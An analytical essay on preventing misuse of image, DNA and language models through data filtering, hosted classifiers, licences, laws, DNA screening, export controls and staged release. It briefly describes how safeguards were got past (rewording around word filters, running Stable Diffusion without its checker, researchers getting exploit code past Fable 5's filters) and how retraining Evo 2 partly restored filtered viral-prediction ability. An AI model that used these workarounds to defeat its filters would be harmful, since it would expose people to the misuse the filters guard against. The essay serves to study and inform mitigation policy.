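*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for its image model DALL·E 2 in 2022. The company used classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It set them to catch nearly everything, even if that meant many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

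To test its filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and some women. This was because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that pictures of women online are more often sexualised, and that its classifiers were also biased.

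Its remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more during training. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each picture the weight

*w* = *P*(unfiltered | picture) / *P*(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gave an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, the picture got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, as if it appeared four times in the training data. Pictures that resembled what the filter had removed got high weights. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting restores the balance between groups but not the variety, because it counts some of the remaining pictures more heavily without bringing back the removed ones.

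A year later, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against women. OpenAI could measure the damage from broad filtering, and that damage outweighed the pressure to filter more, as it had at Stability AI when users complained about the missing people.

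OpenAI could do this partly because it kept DALL·E 3 on its own servers, where it could also check requests and finished pictures. People can combine harmless ingredients to get past those checks too. Someone who wants a bloody scene can ask for "red liquid", which a filter on the word "blood" will miss.

### What Evo 2 left out

DNA models raise the same questions, with higher stakes. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained Evo 2 on about 9 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. Biologists can use it to judge whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease, or to propose new sequences.

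Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, out of its training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they intended to publish the model and did not want it to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the release of the weights, code and training data, so the developers could not rely on a hosted filter. *Nature* published the final paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026.

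The exclusion worked on the model as released. One test used perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next letter:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Here *N* is the number of letters in the sequence, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at position *i*. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each of them an equal chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that is always certain and right has a perplexity of 1. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. Its predictions of how mutations affect those viruses' proteins had no relation to laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

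The developers also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Two teams tested that warning within the year.

### How much ability came back

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well a biological model predicts the sequences of human viruses, the effects of mutations, and the severity of disease. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a retrained Evo 2 could recognise, in a virus it had never seen, mutations that help the virus evade immunity.

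Both teams retrained the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion weights. Their main results on mutations are below. Rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the observed one, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen mutation that evades immunity higher than a randomly chosen one that does not.

| Test | Chance level | Evo 2 as released | After retraining | For comparison |
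|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, rank correlation (Wei and colleagues) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | Similar for a protein model trained without this filter |
| Recognising immune evasion, AUROC (Black and colleagues) | 0.5 | About 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a tool built for the task |

Retraining clearly restored some of the filtered ability, and it took little computation. In BioRiskEval's sequence test, Evo 2 needed less than an hour of retraining on a single specialised chip to predict a virus it had not seen about as well as it predicts harmless DNA, provided that the retraining data included close relatives of that virus. Much longer retraining on more distant relatives achieved little. Perplexity fell by about a fifth in one test and did not fall significantly in the other.

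Retraining recovered little of the ability, however. A rank correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranking. The retrained Evo 2 matched an unfiltered model mainly because that model is also poor at this task. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, summarising the work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call Evo 2's predictions too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponise easily. Black and colleagues' result supports this view. Someone who wanted to predict immune evasion would do better with the existing specialised tool, so the retrained model adds little risk on that task.

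Wei and colleagues make the more surprising claim that Evo 2 had some of the dangerous knowledge despite the filtering. They fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity, without changing its weights, and got a correlation of about 0.16 for mutations and up to 0.46 for the severity of influenza in mice. But the formula also learns from measured examples, so not all of this comes from Evo 2. As a check, the researchers did the same with Llama, a language model not built for DNA. Going by the margins they report, Llama reached about 0.10 and 0.26, so more than half of each correlation was available without a DNA model. The remainder suggests that Evo 2 learned something useful about viruses from the other genomes it was trained on, which would be a biological case of combination. Influenza was the only virus in the severity test, so it is unknown whether that result holds for other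 viruses.

Low average scores are not entirely reassuring because, as Black and colleagues point out, failed designs matter less for misuse than for medicine. A malicious person can try many designs, while a vaccine has to work. Neither team tested whether the retrained model could design viruses, and neither used the larger version of Evo 2, with 40 billion weights. The results date from 2025. In August 2026, Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reported that Evo 2's designs for a virus that kills *E. coli* bacteria had exceeded expectations in the laboratory, and that some scientists worried about misuse. The training data included *E. coli* viruses, so this result shows how capable the model is where nothing was removed, but not that the exclusion failed.

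As a control, Black and colleagues retrained another copy of Evo 2 on bacterial viruses alone, and it remained no better than chance at recognising immune evasion. This is weak evidence about the effect of also removing bacterial viruses from the training data, because Evo 2 had already seen many of them and nobody trained a version without them. But it gives no reason to think that removing them would prevent much, and doing so would deprive researchers of a possible treatment for infections that resist antibiotics.

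### Specialised facts and recombined abilities

The results for images fit O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering holds up well for specialised facts concentrated in a few documents. For example, a model trained on everything else in chemistry may still be unable to guess the temperature at which a particular reaction works.

Filtering works poorly when a model can assemble the ability from common parts, as it can with threatening pictures, humiliating scenes and scam letters to pensioners. A scam letter needs only good prose and some knowledge of families, so a model trained without any examples could still write one. Removing those parts too would leave the model unable to write an ordinary letter to a relative. Nudity is an intermediate case. Filtering reduces it noticeably, but pictures of clothed people and ordinary anatomy supply part of what the model needs.

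Evo 2 shows that a filter doesn't necessarily last just because the data it removes is concentrated. Viral genomes are easy to find and remove because databases label them by species. But a virus uses the same genetic code as its host and often closely resembles its relatives, so a model can learn a lot from a little new data. The excluded sequences were also public, which made them easy to supply. Comparisons with language models are rough because the studies measured different abilities, but a filter probably lasts longer when the data it removes is hard both to infer and to obtain.

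A developer can tell which kind of ability it is facing by training a small model on filtered data and testing it, then retraining it briefly and testing it again. If the ability disappears and does not return, the filter works. If the ability survives the filter, removing one more ingredient from the training data is worthwhile only if a second small model shows a large further drop in the ability and users can do without that ingredient. If the ability disappears but returns after brief retraining, a stricter filter will probably delay its return only slightly, and the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

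## Controls outside the model

A developer can leave a model's knowledge alone and try to control what people do with it. The controls range from software that checks each request to laws against publishing fake nudes. Unlike a training-data filter, they can take context into account, but some work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

### The original Stable Diffusion check

The first version of Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, could draw nudity, so Hugging Face's software for running it checked every finished picture. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, explains the method. The software turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, using a model that gives similar numbers to pictures and words with similar meanings. It then compares this embedding with 17 others, each of which stands for a concept to block. The measure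 of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows:

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) = (*v* · *c*ᵢ) / (|*v*| |*c*ᵢ|)

Here *v* is the picture's embedding and *c*ᵢ is the embedding of concept *i*. A value near 1 means a close match. Each concept has its own threshold, *t*ᵢ, and the user sees a black rectangle if, for any of the 17 concepts,

cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) − *t*ᵢ + *a* > 0.

The adjustment *a* is normally zero. It rises to 0.01 if the picture matches a concept on a second, shorter list, which makes the check slightly stricter about the first list. The published code gives the concepts only as numbers, but Javier Rando and colleagues worked out the words behind them in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The 17 concepts on the first list were all sexual, and the shorter list was about young children, so the check was an early attempt to catch the combination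 of the two, which had worried Mostaque.

It did nothing about gore, impersonation or disinformation. The model's documentation listed these as misuse and relied on users to avoid them. The check also made mistakes. Boykis asked for a picture of dolphins and got a black rectangle, with no indication of which concept the image had resembled.

Checking a picture this way takes very little computing time, but anyone who ran the model could skip it. The check was separate code, so people who downloaded only the model got no filter. The remaining option for a developer determined to publish the weights was to filter the training data, which Stability AI did for version 2.

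AI Horde, a network of volunteers who lend their computers to make pictures for strangers, later used a more selective check. *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, by the network's founder, describes how the software scores each finished picture for signs of childhood and for sexual content, and blocks it only if both are present. At first the check wrongly blocked nude pictures of pregnant women because the scoring model associated them with infants, so the founder added a correction. The founder reports very few remaining false positives, mostly in anime, but gives no count. When a commenter objected to the filter, the founder replied that the software is free and anyone may run an uncensored version.

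### Hosted filters and over-blocking

Users cannot switch off a filter that runs on the company's own server, but the filter may still be crude. Gahntz (2023) recalls in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* that Midjourney once refused any request containing the word "cervix".

Anthropic's current filters for chemical and biological weapons are much more precise. The company wrote rules about what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and used a model to turn the rules into training examples for a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

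The second version works in two stages. A small program reads the internal activity that the model already produces while answering, so it needs almost no extra computation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines both the request and the answer. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it never refuses requests itself. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness. No attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, according to the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

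A filter that blocks an average of 0.05% of requests can still over-block heavily in one field. If one request in a thousand is about virology and the filter blocks half of those, it reaches that average without blocking anything else, but virologists will find the product of little use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company deliberately redirected almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier,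 which cut biology redirections by about 85%. People could then ask about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions, but requests about professional virology and drug design still went to the weaker model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a direct measurement of the trade-off for an image generator. OpenAI reran conversations in which testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. Blocking requests and finished pictures left 4.5% of responses unsafe. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced this to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

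| Filter | Published figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifier, first version | 0.38 percentage points | Additional refusals of harmless requests |
| Anthropic's weapons classifier, second version | 0.05% | Harmless requests refused in a month of real use |
| Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with any redirection, justified or not |
| GPT-4o images, blocking only | 5.9% | Permitted requests refused in the testers' conversations |
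| GPT-4o images, blocking and chat refusals | 14.4% | The same |

These figures cannot be used to rank the filters, because the companies counted different things and the testers' conversations contained far more borderline requests than ordinary use does. More recent figures leave out over-blocking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that the main model showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of requests designed to provoke one. The filters blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 77.0% produced harmless pictures. Without a count of wrongly blocked requests, outsiders cannot tell how much harmless use OpenAI blocked to reach that 1.09%.

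Some hosted filters have widened this year and others have narrowed, so they only partly support the slippery-slope argument. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity filters on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that this can get in the way of legitimate users. In September, by contrast, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the new model look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them.

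Companies can also look for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives Claude a short instruction after each response to assess whether the conversation was harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic says the method found large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

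A 1% false-positive rate would be hard to accept in a filter that blocked people. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million the monitor would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 13 of every 14 flags would be false. The monitor is more useful for deciding which conversations a person should review first.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a requirement to keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It has since let eligible companies opt out while it builds a system that stores the records in those companies' own cloud accounts.

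### Licences and platform rules

A licence can forbid harmful uses of a model after its weights are public. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Such a licence takes the developer little effort, but it can inconvenience legitimate users, who have to work out what vague prohibitions mean. The model also does not count as open source under the usual definition, which does not allow restrictions on use.

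The licence still applies after a download, but the developer cannot see what happens on a private computer. A hospital or a bank will probably obey the licence because it could be sued. Someone already committing fraud has little reason to care about breaking a contract. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, whose terms forbid military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the weights back. Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse such licences prevent.

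Sites that distribute models have more practical power. In June 2022, Yannick Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan. Hugging Face blocked downloads but kept the model's page and the discussion of it online. According to Gahntz, the company told Kilcher that it could find no licence or access check that would restrict the model to research. Some users called this censorship. Two months later, Hugging Face published guidelines for such cases so that developers would know the rules.

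A platform's rules apply only on that platform. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find for a while and may have put off some casual users, but the models stayed in circulation.

### Laws against the harmful act or product

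Governments can prohibit a harmful act regardless of the software used to commit it. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

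The Act applies equally to someone using a hosted service and someone with a downloaded model. It places almost no burden on developers and leaves artists free to draw nudes. Its weakness is that it takes effect only after a picture has been posted. The victim has to find and report the picture, and the police have to identify who posted it. The short deadline also encourages websites to remove pictures before checking the complaints, so a false complaint can take down a lawful picture, which is another form of over-blocking. There is still no good published estimate of the Act's effect on the number of fake nudes.

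The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the ban was added by an amendment to the EU's AI Act, whose fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

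The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect, but an earlier American case suggests what to expect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California. Because a business needs customers, payments and advertising, the authorities have several ways to reach it that they lack against somebody who makes the same pictures at home with an open-weight model.

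### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who has designed a virus on a computer for use as a weapon still needs the physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the design came from a hosted model, a downloaded model or a textbook.

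Screening DNA orders takes money and staff time, since a harmless gene can resemble a dangerous one and someone has to check the match. This puts companies that screen at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. In 2024 the White House tried to reduce this disadvantage with a framework that told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. The next administration ordered a revision of the framework in May 2025.

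The evidence that screening works is mixed. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved test. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, without making any, and found that many of the new versions passed the screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

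The Microsoft result is encouraging because the repair protected against misuse of every model, including those already downloaded. The MIT result shows that good software doesn't help if a company fails to use it properly. Desktop machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could also weaken this control unless their manufacturers build in screening.

### Export controls

Export controls limit who abroad may receive a technology. The American government has tried to apply them to model weights, hosted access and chips.

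In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule controlling the export of the weights of some closed models. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. It therefore restricted only weights that companies were already guarding. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The government applied controls to hosted access on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government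 standoff*).

Officials had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison is a test of marginal risk, and the government needed such a test before shutting off a model worldwide. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more ordinary programming work.

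The order stopped both foreigners and Americans from using Fable 5, and nobody has shown that it prevented an attack. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The government could not have cut off access to Kimi K2.7 in the same way, because other people already had copies on their own computers.

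Controls work better on things that people cannot copy. Sherman notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Advanced chips are physical goods, but controls on them have also had limited results. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites evidence that these controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies, but they did not stop DeepSeek from producing competitive open-weight models. Chinese developers might have been further ahead with more chips, though nobody can observe that directly.

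Controlling exports of open-weight models would require developers to check who was downloading them, and Just Security objects that this would defeat the purpose of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. American politicians have also considered restricting Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that the Treasury secretary has described sanctions as "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

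### Whether a model can be safe in itself

Some people argue that controls like these should provide most of the protection against misuse, because safety depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The harm depends on who sends the email, to whom, and where its link leads. Making the model refuse such requests would block a great deal of honest business writing, but allowing them would also help fraudsters. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the context is visible, such as in email filters and web browsers.

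Anthropic's products support part of this view. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, yet the company considers one suitable for the public and the other only for vetted users. Deciding whether a model is safe therefore requires knowing who will use it and which filters surround it, not just examining its weights.

The contents of the weights still matter. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so more context about a request would not change the decision to refuse it. A model that never learned a weapons protocol cannot reproduce it, whatever reason the user gives. Developers can therefore settle a few questions about misuse before release by filtering the training data, though most remain open.

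The main reply is that the more permanent a harm is, the weaker the case for relying on controls that act after it has happened. If an email filter misses a scam, the bank can sometimes refund the money, and the filter's makers can learn from the mistake. A court can punish somebody for publishing a fake nude, but it can't make viewers forget the picture. After an engineered pandemic there may be no useful remedy, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

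Screening DNA orders is a control outside the model that acts before the harm, so it offers an option besides filtering the model and punishing people afterwards. Several imperfect controls can also be much stronger together than any one alone. Suppose a hosted filter stops 95% of attempts to misuse a biology model, and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest. One attempt in a hundred then gets through. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model without the hosted filter, and twenty in a hundred get through. These numbers are invented, and the calculation makes the optimistic assumption that people who beat the filter are no better than anyone else at beating the screening. A developer planning an open release would have to make up for losing the hosted filter with a data filter whose effect survives retraining, or with better screening by companies it does not control.

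## Releasing a model in stages

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the filters on the developer's servers. Staged release delays this and gives the developer several chances to decide not to go further.

### How the procedure works

The developer first chooses who gets access, preferably people who can find faults or prepare defences. Before they start using the model, the developer writes down what evidence would justify the next stage and what would rule it out. It then collects the evidence and widens access, keeps it the same, or withdraws the model.

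Imagine a company whose model can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. It might first release the model to three hundred dubbing studios and the fraud teams of a few banks. It could promise to open the service to the public once the banks' software detects 95% of the copied voices, and to shut it down if anyone uses a studio account to make ransom calls. The 95% threshold would mean very little if the company chose it after seeing the results.

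A first stage without misuse is weak evidence that misuse will be rare after a wider release. If a share *p* of users would misuse a model, the chance that none of the first *n* users does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 200 people try a model and nobody misuses it, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or more than 22,000 people out of 1.5 million. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every case of misuse and that the first users resemble later ones, although companies usually pick the first users because they trust them.

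Testers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to publish anything embarrassing about its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

Staging can fail even with good testers. Somebody may leak the weights, or build an equivalent model, before the last stage. The developer may never say what would make it stop the release. The steps may be so slow that defenders get access too late to use it.

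### Solaiman's scale of access

Irene Solaiman worked on an early staged release at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face. Her 2023 paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More as time goes on | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
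| Hosted | Send requests through a website or chat app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the weights, though other parts, such as the training data, may be missing | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Use the weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by more than a thousand researchers |

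Outsiders can audit and study a more open model more easily, but its developer has less control over misuse. Closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, whose staff decide for everybody else what output is acceptable. At the levels between fully open and fully closed, a developer can also restrict access to approved users. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloads, since researchers share files with friends, but still of some use as a barrier.

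Staged release is an odd fit for the second rung of Solaiman's scale, because it is a way of moving along the scale rather than a point on it. Solaiman places GPT-2 there based on its original release, and notes that it might count as downloadable today. The scale is more useful for describing where each stage of a release begins and ends, but it offers little help in deciding how long a stage should last. Solaiman found no standard period, and thought that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

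Solaiman also plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 by how open they were. Language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly towards the open end, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, were mostly closed. Closed and limited releases became more common after GPT-2.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It had 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. It could write a page of fairly convincing news about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, though it sometimes described fires burning under water.

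In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment, saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

OpenAI adopted staged release only in May. It released increasingly large versions to the public while giving selected partners early access to larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, which it published that August, explained that the gaps between releases left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

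| Month in 2019 | Weights | Reasons OpenAI gave for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a weaker version |
| May | 355 million | It was much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found no malicious use and several helpful ones, such as completing computer code |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was still no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

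In August, OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. In November, OpenAI added Cornell's credibility scores for the three larger versions of GPT-2, which were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, another partner, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need at least 99.9%.

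These results don't all favour release. The Middlebury work showed that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI wrote in August that the Cornell results made it more cautious. It released the full model in November partly because that model's output was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's. But OpenAI had never said how large an increase would have been too large. In August it had said only that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans.

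OpenAI also could not see what people did with downloaded copies. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### The criticism of GPT-2's release

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, replied the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that training a copy in a month would take 80 graphics chips and cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore give people at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard thought the delay was worthwhile, and compared it to the time security researchers give a software company to fix a flaw before they publish it.

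But $100,000 is very little to a government that wants to influence a foreign election. That cost would price out small organisations and the public, who need the same tools to recognise and answer disinformation. Howard didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, was firmer, and VentureBeat reported her view that withholding the model hurt students and poorly funded researchers while doing little to stop malicious people from making a copy.

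Hugh Zhang objected on different grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them, as photo editing did, so publicity protects people better than secrecy. Zhang would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

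The Photoshop argument works reasonably well for fake news but badly for spam, which succeeds if it fools only a few readers in a million, and for fake nudes, which can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake.

Howard's cost estimate proved fairly accurate. By late August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own 1.5-billion-weight copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the computing cost at about $50,000 and notes that neither student had worked on language models before. More than five groups had already told OpenAI privately that they had replicated GPT-2. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a copy and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Leahy changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI.

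MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019) collected opinions on the staged release. Cohen thought that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like it were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in a staged release of a model so easy to copy, but thought the precedent might help later. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also defended the release as a precedent, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle dangerous research and that somebody had to create the first one.

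The students' copy is also a rough test of what withholding GPT-2 achieved. Anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size from late August, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. Two months is a short time, and OpenAI had a limited view of any misuse, but this suggests that GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage whether or not it was withheld. By then OpenAI was continuing the staged release mainly to give other developers a complete example of one. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, followed that example by holding back their larger models that year.

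### From DALL·E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI was more careful with its image model DALL·E 2 in 2022, and kept the weights private throughout. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the first users were 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people. In May, after early users had made more than 3 million pictures, the company began adding up to 1,000 people a week, adjusting its filters as it went (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). In July it started inviting a million people from the waiting list. It dropped the list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day.

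By then anyone with a decent graphics card could run Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had also planned a staged release, but with very short stages. More than 10,000 testers tried the model on hosted servers. In August, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers who applied and promised a public release "soon". The company set the public release for 22 August, but somebody leaked the weights first. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after the hosted release. The AI Incident Database, which lists reported harms from AI, records in *Incident 314* that users of the forum 4chan made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates the incident to 17 August.

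The leak made the weights public only a few days before Stability AI planned to publish them. If a company had planned a year of private research before release, it would have lost almost all of that time.

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew told this story in a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stephen Casper later worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The essay credits OpenAI with filtering the training data, hiring outside testers, blocking requests that named famous people, and banning persistent offenders. Its writers knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures out of DALL·E 2. But OpenAI had also shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked. Less than five months later, people could make fake nudes with another developer's model, which OpenAI's filters did not cover. OpenAI's long report on DALL·E 2's risks hardly mentioned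 that others might copy the model.

Casper and colleagues call this a slippery slope from a guarded release to an unguarded one. A few weeks later, Stable Diffusion 2's users feared a slope in the opposite direction, where one filter would lead to more.

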